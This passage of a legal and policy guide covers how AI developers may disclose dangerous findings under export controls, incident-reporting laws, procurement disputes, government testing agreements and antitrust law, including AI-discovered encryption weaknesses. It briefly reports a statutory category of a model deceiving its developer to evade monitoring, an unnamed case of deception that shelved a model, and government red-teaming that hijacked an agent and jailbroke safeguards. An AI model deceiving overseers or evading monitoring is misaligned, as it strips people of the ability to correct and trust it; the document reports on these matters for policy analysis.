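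The regulations do not apply to unclassified information that is already published, meaning that the public can get it and freely share it. A blog post, paper or open conference talk counts as published, but a confidential exchange among members of the Frontier Model Forum does not. Encryption software must meet extra conditions. A company may therefore need a licence to send a controlled method privately to a trusted engineer abroad, even though it may post the same method online without one. Avoiding the paperwork is not a good reason to publish a dangerous method, and publication is no defence if the information was classified, nuclear or covered by a contract.

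The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 briefly created a separate control on model parameters, requiring a licence to export those of the most advanced closed models to any country. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, it exempted open-weight models, as well as closed models trained with less computing power than would be needed to match the best open-weight model. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule.

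### Telling a foreign colleague

If a company shares controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States, the law treats this as a deemed export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A conversation or a look at a screen is enough. US permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

Suppose a researcher wants to show colleagues an export-controlled method for building attacks. The company needs no licence to share it with a Chinese citizen who has US permanent residence. It probably needs none for a Canadian on a work visa either, because few controls apply to Canada, but it probably does need one for a Chinese citizen on the same kind of visa. The company can label the few controlled documents and restrict access only to those, so the whole safety team can still see everything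 else. It cannot avoid the problem by hiring only Americans, because US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by citizenship, and the Justice Department has warned that export rules do not justify doing so.

Software can also give people unintended access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns about internal tools and automated agents that pass a foreign employee's requests to a controlled model. A searchable archive of safety tests could create the same problem.

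Export rules can apply to help as well as to technology, and safety advice is not automatically exempt. BIS, the Commerce Department's export office, has warned in guidance that a US person may need a licence to provide "support" that could assist the training of AI models for companies headquartered in China.

### What an is-informed letter can do

The Commerce Department can change the export rules for a single company overnight by sending it an is-informed letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. This power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and its regulations. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers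 in China. Broader public rules have often followed.

A letter to Anthropic on June 12, 2026 went much further. It required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States, could receive the company's Fable and Mythos models. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
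- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds have weaknesses. The letter treats the model itself as technology but doesn't identify any controlled product that the model is needed to build or use. It also treats remote access as an export, although BIS concluded in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud is not an export. Congress is considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS lacks that power now. And a rule about military intelligence in certain countries is a strange basis for a worldwide requirement. In the letter's favour, Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of diversion a factual basis.

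Another difficulty is that section 4817 covers technologies that several departments have identified together, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the letter had no interagency review and needed none, as S&P Global (2026) reported. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued, arguing among other things that the department exceeded its powers. That will be hard to argue because ECRA exempts most such decisions from the ordinary law on challenging agencies.

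A company that receives such a letter has to comply before disputing it, because a wilful violation can bring 20 years in prison. It can still warn the public in general terms. The June letter did not cover risk information, but a future one could cover the technical details of a finding, and the company would then need a licence to show them to a foreign engineer. The June letter is also a threat to other companies. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they skip the voluntary process for showing new models to the government.

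### Duties to report an incident

Other laws require a developer to speak. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
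- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version of SB 315 from before it was signed, has the same list. New York has aligned some of its key definitions with California's, according to *New York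 Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

California requires developers to report only a narrow list of incidents. They don't have to report spies stealing a model's parameters if nobody is hurt, or a test revealing a capability of concern, such as the ability to find weaknesses in encryption. The state might still learn about such a capability, because large developers must send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Whether the deception that made OpenAI shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was reportable depends on how it appeared, since deception in a test built to elicit it doesn't count.

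The EU AI Act has a lower threshold. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 computing operations in training. California and Illinois start at 10^26. A "serious incident" under the Act is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds theft of model parameters, which signatories should report within five days. The Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so lawyers can argue about accidents with unreleased models. (High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, have a separate reporting duty under Article 73.)

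| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | How the law protects secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public-records requests; officials must "strongly consider" security and trade secrets before forwarding it |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Exempt from public-records requests; officials may consider the same risks before forwarding it |
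| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Exempt from public-records requests; officials must "strongly consider" the same risks |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and security interests |

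The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) confirms the deadline and recipients in the signed Illinois law. The other details come from the earlier text, so counsel should check them against the final act.

The reporting period can begin when a company has a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, before it is sure. If engineers in New York have good evidence of an incident on Friday evening, the report is due on Monday evening, even if the investigation lasts another week. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lets the developer amend its report later, as do the other two states, which partly addresses the Frontier Model Forum's complaint about short deadlines. When there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require notice to the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

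A state report needs little technical detail. California and New York ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer can provide all of this without describing the method of attack. California lets developers redact secrets from documents they publish, but the clause allowing this does not mention incident reports, so it is safer to leave secrets out of them. If a developer misses a deadline, New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Private citizens cannot sue under New York's act.

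### When a foreign regulator wants what US officials want withheld

Suppose a criminal uses an American model to exploit an unknown software flaw and shuts down part of a European power grid. The developer must report the incident to the AI Office, but the NSA asks it to say nothing about the flaw until American systems are safe.

The developer must find out whether the NSA's request is legally binding. If it isn't, it is no defence against an EU fine, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the details are classified or need an export licence, the developer is not allowed to send them, but that rarely blocks the whole report. Article 55 requires relevant information about the incident and possible corrective measures. The developer can usually name the model, describe the damage and explain what it has done to prevent a repeat, all without describing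 the flaw. It should send that much on time and say that US law prevents it from sending the rest. It can then apply for a licence or ask US officials to brief their European counterparts.

The NSA would have some reason to worry, because the AI Office may pass a report to authorities in several countries. Article 78 requires them all to keep it confidential, but each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

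EU law gives an American company no clear grounds to refuse if the regulator insists on information. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets member states withhold information to protect their essential security interests, but it doesn't extend that right to foreign developers. The US and the EU could also clash over access to the model itself. The AI Act lets the European Commission test general-purpose models, and a letter as broad as the one Anthropic received in June would require a licence for every foreign tester in Brussels. A developer in this position would probably obey the US government, because its staff can go to prison for export violations, while the penalties under the AI Act are only fines. It would do better to ask both sides, before anything goes wrong, which channel they would accept.

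Conflicts with state law are easier to resolve, because valid federal law overrides a conflicting state duty. California and New York may both let developers comply by reporting under an equivalent federal scheme, but New York also requires developers to send it a copy of the federal report at the same time. If the federal report contained classified details, a developer could not lawfully send that copy to state officials who lack clearances.

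### Pressure through procurement: the Anthropic designation

A government can also punish a company by refusing to buy from it. The best-documented case began as an argument over how the Pentagon could use Claude, not over sharing risk information, but it centred on Anthropic's statements about its model's limits.

In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept those two restrictions and gave up most of the others. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not reliably carry out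 lethal autonomous warfare and that using it for surveillance might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with it. Hegseth made a formal determination on March 3, and on March 6 the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

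The Pentagon argues that no supplier should be able to veto lawful military operations and that it cannot trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, agrees, arguing that a supplier of critical AI that reserves control over lawful uses leaves commanders uncertain whether the system will work when they need it. Anthropic says that the restrictions reflected what Claude could safely do and that the government punished it for saying so. It had offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

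The Pentagon used two laws to designate Anthropic, and courts have ruled in opposite ways on them. On August 27 a federal judge in California ruled that the designation under a defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, was illegal retaliation for protected speech. By then the government had retreated from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was about trust.

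On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the Pentagon considered authorised, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

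The Pentagon can therefore continue to exclude Claude. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

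The California ruling is encouraging for a developer deciding whether to speak, but it came six months after the ban. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and a developer with government customers should include a similar risk in its commercial cost, c. Tact may not help much, since the government cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" even though Amodei had explained the restrictions to officials privately and in detail.

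### Five findings and who may hear them

The table applies these rules to five sample findings. It assumes that none of the information came from a government contract or briefing and that no is-informed letter applies. It combines legal limits with ordinary caution. Antitrust law is a separate reason not to tell competitors about prices or release plans.

| Finding | Public | US competitor | Foreign colleague or company | US government |
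|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that the safeguards blocked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A jailbreak, with the exact prompts | Only in general terms until developers have fixed it | Yes, if its models may have the same flaw | Yes, if it can help fix the flaw and counsel has checked the export rules | Yes |
| A model's ability to find weaknesses in encryption | That it exists and what users should do | Which behaviour to test for, but not the method | The same general warning; the method only after an export check | Yes, including the method, through a secure channel |
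| Model output that may contain nuclear weapon design details | No | No | No | Energy Department first, by a channel it approves |
| A working exploit for an unpatched software flaw | No; publish advice when a patch is ready | Only if it is responsible for fixing the software | Only if it is responsible for fixing the software, after an export check | Yes, through a secure channel |

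## Reporting a dangerous finding to the US government

A developer can usually tell the US government more than it can tell anyone else, including how an attack works. But it has to choose which office to tell, and their aims differ. CAISI mainly helps companies improve their safeguards. The NSA can judge whether an attack on encryption works, but it may also want to use the attack. Apart from the mandatory incident reports, reporting is voluntary, so a developer can try to settle the terms before it shares anything.

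### Testing agreements with CAISI

CAISI gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements with individual developers. It signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, under its former name. The agreements let government staff test major new models before and after release, and work with the developers on research into measuring and reducing risks. CAISI has no legal power to block a release.

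In a typical test, the developer gives CAISI access to a model or its safeguards. CAISI's staff attack it and privately report what worked, then the developer fixes the problems and the testers try again. In 2025 they tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a web browser and other software on its user's behalf. They found two new security flaws and combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. In about half of their attempts, they could take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards after CAISI and Britain's AISI found a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of request.

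In both cases the flaw was in the developer's own product, so the developer could fix it alone. The agreements are less useful when a model finds a flaw in something other people own.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The executive order created a separate process for models that are good at hacking. It works as follows:

1. Officials measure a model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark.
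2. The NSA decides whether the result makes it a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before release, under terms that protect the company's confidential information.

The order also provides for a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which should help the people responsible for the software to fix them.

Because the benchmark is classified, a developer can't tell on its own whether its next model will be covered. It should plan for any model with a record score on public hacking tests to be covered. A model that gives expert help with biological weapons but is poor at hacking would not be covered, so the developer would have to report that problem to CAISI.

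The review is also tied to a release, but a dangerous finding may come from a model that is never released. If an internal model discovers a weakness in the encryption that banks use, the weakness is just as serious whether or not the company sells the model.

(President Trump signed another order in June, Executive Order 14412, which is about replacing old encryption and not about testing models. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, a June order on that subject gave agencies until 2035 to finish the work, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems.)

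### Why the review window shrank from 90 days to 30

A draft of the June 2 order had a 90-day review window, and competition with China is the most likely reason it was shortened. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed models in December, so a 90-day delay to a release would have used up almost the whole lead, and a 30-day delay about a third. The real delay would often be shorter, because a company can prepare its launch while officials are testing.

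Officials' later statements support this explanation. The NSA told Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, that it wants American technology to be "developed at full speed". The agency said this six months after the order, so it is only indirect evidence of what officials were thinking in June. Developers also had a commercial reason to want a short review, since a company that waits can lose customers to American competitors too.

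Thirty days is a short time to test a model that does advanced research. An Anthropic model found a new attack on a weakened cipher in about a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. A government team with 30 days could run out of time checking a single such result.

### What has been put into operation

According to VandeHei, the NSA is reviewing unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. How these reviews relate to the June order is less clear. The order describes voluntary, time-limited access, which does not explain how the administration could have rejected several models or pulled them back. Developers should therefore not treat 30 days as a guaranteed maximum.

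The NSA also lists a Super Intelligence Security Center as part of its office that works with companies. This is apparently the new name for the AI Security Center it opened in 2023. CAISI is still involved too. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told both CAISI and the NSA about their progress on the mathematics behind encryption.

The clearinghouse would be of limited use for a weakness in the underlying mathematics, which would affect thousands of products at once and which no single company could repair. It suits a flaw in a program, where somebody can write a patch and send it to users. In the encryption case, the companies dealt directly with the agencies.

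| Route | What the developer provides | Most useful for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreement | Access to a model or its safeguards | Failed safeguards and dangerous abilities of any kind | CAISI's role and staff keep changing |
| Review under the June 2 order | Access to a covered model for up to 30 days before release | Hacking ability | The threshold is classified, and the review depends on a planned release |
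| Clearinghouse | Details of a software flaw | Flaws that a known supplier can patch | No single supplier can fix a mathematical weakness |
| Direct report to the NSA and CAISI | The finding and the evidence for it | Weaknesses in encryption | The NSA may want to keep the method secret or use it |

### The attacks Anthropic published in July

Anthropic's first important findings about encryption were safe to publish. On July 28 it released two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview had developed with little human help, for about $100,000 each. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes both.

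The first attack is on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for proving that a message or website is genuine). HAWK's designers had entered it in a NIST competition for schemes that can withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Its security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In about 60 hours of work, the model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited.

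For the smallest version of HAWK, this reduced the expected work of finding the secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as people had thought, and it would then lose much of its appeal.

The other attack is on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for keeping data private. The standard version, AES-128, scrambles data in 10 rounds, and researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge its safety margin. The model sped up the best attack of its type on seven rounds by a factor of 200 to 800. An attacker would still need to have 2^105 messages of their own choosing encrypted with the same key, which is impossible in practice.

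Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and posted it to NIST's public mailing list on the day of publication. It gave advance copies to the US government and to companies, then released both methods in full, with working code for the HAWK attack and a record of the model's reasoning about AES.

In the same post, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with an immediate real-world effect, and wrote that academia, government and industry should all help answer that question. A few months later, the companies and the government had to decide what to do largely without academics' help.

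### Weaknesses in encryption that people use

The later findings by Anthropic and OpenAI concern encryption that protects the internet today. According to VandeHei, the companies have not cracked it but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Private talks with the Trump administration began in the summer.

In their joint statement of December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI describe "close consultation on what to disclose and when" with the government. They add that they had emphasised the need to move quickly as well as responsibly, which may mean that officials were slower than they wanted. The companies are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, which gives rivals less information but also prevents outsiders from calculating how long the public waited for a warning.

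Anthropic published separate research on November 30 about lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. It had first shown the results to the US government and the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a group of outside cryptographers. Matishak and Martin report that, according to Anthropic, the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered the company's long-term confidence in one family of lattices. Two days after publication, the government told everyone to move to post-quantum encryption faster, and many people understandably confused the two announcements.

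### The official warning of December 2

The NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House cyber office confirmed in a joint statement on December 2 that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". According to the NSA's copy of the statement, they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but called for faster upgrades.

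In a separate notice, the NSA told owners of systems that hold classified or sensitive military information to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency explained that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

That is why a weakness can be urgent before anyone is able to exploit it. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until somebody can break it. The data is at risk if

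x + y > z

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years and the hospital needs 3 years to change its systems. Its present encryption then has to hold for 13 years. The AI findings may have shortened the time until that encryption can be broken, and a late warning delays the start of the 3-year change.

The NSA's guidance gave operators more to act on than the joint statement. The agency told them to find and remove several encryption methods, some of which are common on websites and in cryptocurrencies, and suggested that 3,072-bit RSA, a larger version of an old method, might serve as a stopgap. It did not say that any of the listed methods was broken. The government does not currently approve any of them for national security systems, so the list is weak evidence of what the companies found.

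*Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the warning the same day. British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery and no immediate threat, so at least one ally knew something about the discovery.

Outsiders soon started guessing. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's encryption library, concluded from the guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common method, were probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, whose company had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA were affected. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the notices. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects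 these and other hints. Neither the government nor the two AI companies have confirmed any of them.

### The reported request to pause

The NSA also asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their AI cryptography work, and all three did, according to anonymous sources in Geo News' copy of a Reuters report, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic had been waiting since October and Google had practically stopped in November. The agency wanted to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with it, according to a New York Times report that Digg summarised in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

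The NSA has shared proposals for stricter rules with the companies. They include:

- government security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work
- limits on how far commercial users can employ AI to find weaknesses in encryption
- a "first look" for the NSA at any significant finding

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, or who would enforce them. The government's power to classify research that a company funds itself is doubtful, so the NSA might need the companies to accept the rules by contract. In the 1990s the government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption and eventually gave up most of the effort, partly because of free-speech lawsuits.

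The NSA replied to the reports on December 8, telling Lotz that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" but was helping the companies to defend themselves against foreign intelligence services. This is not a clear denial, because the agency could have asked for a pause in one sensitive field without slowing the rest of AI, and in the statement Lotz quotes it did not say whether it had.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide "who sees what when", Geo News reported. OpenAI had been less deferential a day earlier, when it signed a statement with Anthropic that defended this research as good practice.

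### Comparing the July and December decisions

Anthropic published everything in July but almost nothing about its method in December. Both decisions make sense given who could be harmed and who could fix the flaw.

| | HAWK and AES, July | Encryption in use, December |
|---|---|---|
| Who could be harmed | Nobody at present: HAWK was only a candidate, and the AES attack does not work on the full cipher | Potentially anyone who relies on the affected methods |
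| Who could repair it | HAWK's designers; AES needed no repair | Thousands of separate operators, by replacing the encryption |
| Who heard first | HAWK's authors, the US government and some companies | The US government, then a few companies |
| What the public received | Full methods | A general warning and advice on what to replace |

Full publication in July let other experts check the results without endangering users. Doing the same in December could have given attackers a method years before some operators finished replacing their encryption. It also wouldn't have helped most of those operators, since they can install a new standard without knowing how the old one fails.

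The case for withholding the names of the affected algorithms is weaker. The names would help a bank with limited staff decide which of its systems to change first. They would also tell foreign researchers where to look, but the NSA's list had already led Valsorda to a specific guess within about a day, and a foreign intelligence service can read the same list. Withholding the names protected little if the guess is right, and if it is wrong, some operators may be replacing the wrong systems first.

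### What the companies gained by reporting

Only the government could organise such a broad warning. An AI company that announced alone that common encryption was weak would have seemed to be advertising its model or trying to frighten people. The agencies' statement made the claim more credible, and the eight companies that endorsed it run much of the software and infrastructure that has to change. Google and Mozilla have since sped up their own changes.

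VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than the three AI companies expected, and that all three were pleased with the warning and guidance. This is some evidence that reporting led to action, although the companies have a reason to stay on good terms with the agency.

Even so, the warning could have been more orderly. Bitcoin, which depends on encryption, fell sharply. NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, waited until late on December 3 to publish a short statement that named no algorithms. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will now rush their upgrades and knock important systems offline.

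### Secret and uneven treatment

Some of the people who have to repair the internet apparently learned less than some large companies did. Cloudflare received a briefing, while Valsorda, whose library is used in a lot of software, had to work from clues in a public document. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details have promised to keep quiet and risk losing access if they speak.

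Telling fewer people about a finding reduces the chance of a leak, but large companies are not automatically safer to tell than a few trusted volunteers. A company briefed early can also prepare its products before its competitors do. A developer that reports a finding can lessen this problem by giving the agency a list of the people who maintain the affected software and asking it to brief them.

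Reviews of unreleased models raise a similar concern. If the NSA can block a model's release for reasons that only it and the developer know, competitors can't learn from the danger that officials found or tell whether officials apply the same standard to everyone.

### Fear of a penalty after candour

The three companies told the government about their progress, and the government asked them to stop. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. This comparison exaggerates the loss, because the pause covers cryptography and the 90-day estimate is for AI models in general. But the pause increases the commercial cost of reporting, and the next company may decide to finish its work before telling anyone.

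The draft rules would make that drawback worse. AI companies employ experts from many countries, and the other Reuters source said that some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own research if officials classified it. Such researchers would have a personal reason to oppose an early report.

The June export directive and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon will also make companies nervous, though neither was a punishment for reporting a flaw in encryption. But a company that hid such a finding could expect little goodwill from officials if they discovered it later.

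The government could reduce companies' fear of reporting by promising not to use a voluntary report as grounds for a penalty. The promise would also have to rule out restrictions on research, or at least set an end date for them, because a two-month pause delays a company's work whether or not officials call it a penalty.

### The government's interest in keeping a flaw

An agency that breaks codes can use a secret weakness to read foreign messages, so it has a reason not to disclose one. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, several US government agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence and police work. The NSA runs the process's secretariat. Soghoian thinks the process is biased towards secrecy.

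There is precedent for keeping a dangerous finding secret for years. In 1974, researchers at IBM knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. Coppersmith (1994), one of those researchers, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that IBM kept the technique secret after discussions with the NSA, partly to preserve the American advantage in code-breaking. IBM had protected its own cipher, but designers elsewhere went on producing vulnerable ones until two Israeli cryptographers published the technique in 1990.

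A finding that the government keeps secret can also leak. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. After someone stole and published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, attackers built that tool into WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world in May 2017.

In the 2026 case the NSA did warn the public, which counts against the fear that it would bury the finding. But the warning does not remove the conflict, because the agency can urge Americans to change their encryption while using the method against foreigners who are slower to do so. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA knew about the weaknesses before the companies did. If so, the companies' reports showed that others could now find the weaknesses too, which strengthened the argument for a public warning.

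### Whether research should slow down

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work in cryptography, wants careful disclosure without a slowdown in research. She argued that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). Soghoian agrees and told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

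The NSA's best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. A Chinese intelligence service that stole unfinished work could benefit from American models without having equally good ones of its own. It is sensible for a company with poor security to stop for a few weeks to improve it.

A long pause is much harder to justify, because replacing the encryption will take longer than the American lead is likely to last. Estimates of that lead range from about two to eight months. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which are hurrying, expect to finish changing their own systems only in the first half of 2027, and the US government's deadlines for its most important systems are 2030 and 2031. Chinese developers will probably be able to repeat the work long before most of the world has replaced its encryption.

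Defenders also need this research to test the replacements. HAWK was a candidate for a post-quantum standard, and human reviewers had missed its weakness for two years. If American companies stop this research, the world could adopt a method with a flaw that someone else finds first. The better policy is probably to continue the work in a secure setting and restrict the details, as Goldwasser's position implies.

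### Terms to settle before sending the details

A developer has the most influence before it hands over the method. It can start with a short notice that describes the kind of system affected and how serious the weakness appears to be, then agree on the following points in writing before it sends the rest:

- who may see the method, and whether the agency may use it to gather intelligence
- whether the finding will go through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process
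- when NIST and the people who maintain the affected software will receive a briefing
- a date for a public warning, and the events that would bring it forward, such as a leak or a second discovery
- for any pause, the exact work it covers and the date on which it ends

Security researchers often give a software supplier 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish the details. Publishing a method of breaking widely used encryption on that schedule would be reckless, since nobody can replace the encryption in 90 days. The same deadline may be reasonable for a warning that tells operators what to replace without revealing how the attack works.

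Officials may refuse some of these terms, especially a limit on using the finding for intelligence. The developer should probably report a serious weakness anyway, because it can't organise the repair by itself. It should also tell NIST, so that an agency responsible for protecting civilian systems knows about the problem.

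## Staying within antitrust law when competitors talk or agree to delay

After telling the government about a danger, a developer may want to warn its competitors, or even agree with them not to release a certain kind of model until safeguards are better. US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and company lawyers often discourage both the warning and the agreement. A joint delay carries serious legal risk, though the risk from a well-written warning is small.

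### Illegal in itself, or judged by its effects

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". A company that decides alone to hold back a model has made no agreement, so Section 1 does not apply. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes two tests that courts apply to agreements between companies.

- Some agreements are illegal per se, or in themselves. Price-fixing and dividing up customers are the usual examples. Once a plaintiff proves the agreement, the companies can't defend it by showing that it did some good.
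- Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason". The plaintiff has to show harm to competition, such as higher prices or fewer products. The companies can answer that the agreement also helped competition, and the plaintiff can reply that they could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way.

The choice of test often decides the case. The Justice Department can bring criminal charges, but it normally does so only for conduct that is illegal in itself. Individuals can face up to 10 years in prison, and companies can be fined $100 million or more. Customers can also sue for three times their losses. If a joint delay cost 10 million subscribers $2 a month each for two months, they would lose $40 million and the companies would owe them $120 million. The subscribers could collect the full amount from any one of the companies.

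Courts would almost certainly judge a private warning about a jailbreak under the rule of reason, because it helps competitors improve their products and each of them still decides what to do. The message becomes legally dangerous if the sender includes its own release date or offers to delay its release if the others do the same.

### Why a joint delay can look like a cartel

Felstead describes a "coordinated pausing scheme" in which a developer whose model fails a safety threshold tells its competitors, they all stop developing that type of model, and they start again once they have adequate protections. This may be the most useful safety measure available, but it is an agreement to produce less. Courts have long treated such agreements like price-fixing, because buyers get less for their money.

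Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that even a joint limit on who gets early access to new models could be illegal per se, meaning regardless of its actual effect on competition. A court might apply the more lenient rule of reason to a short pause with a sound technical justification, but few company lawyers would want their company to be the test case.

Companies can also face antitrust suits for agreeing on timing, even if they never discuss prices. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed to hold back pollution-control devices so that none would install them before the others. The carmakers settled that year.

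Public safety is a weak defence in antitrust cases. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument without deciding whether low bids were dangerous. It held that companies cannot defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. One antitrust expert surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this ruling may bar agencies from weighing safety against lost competition at all.

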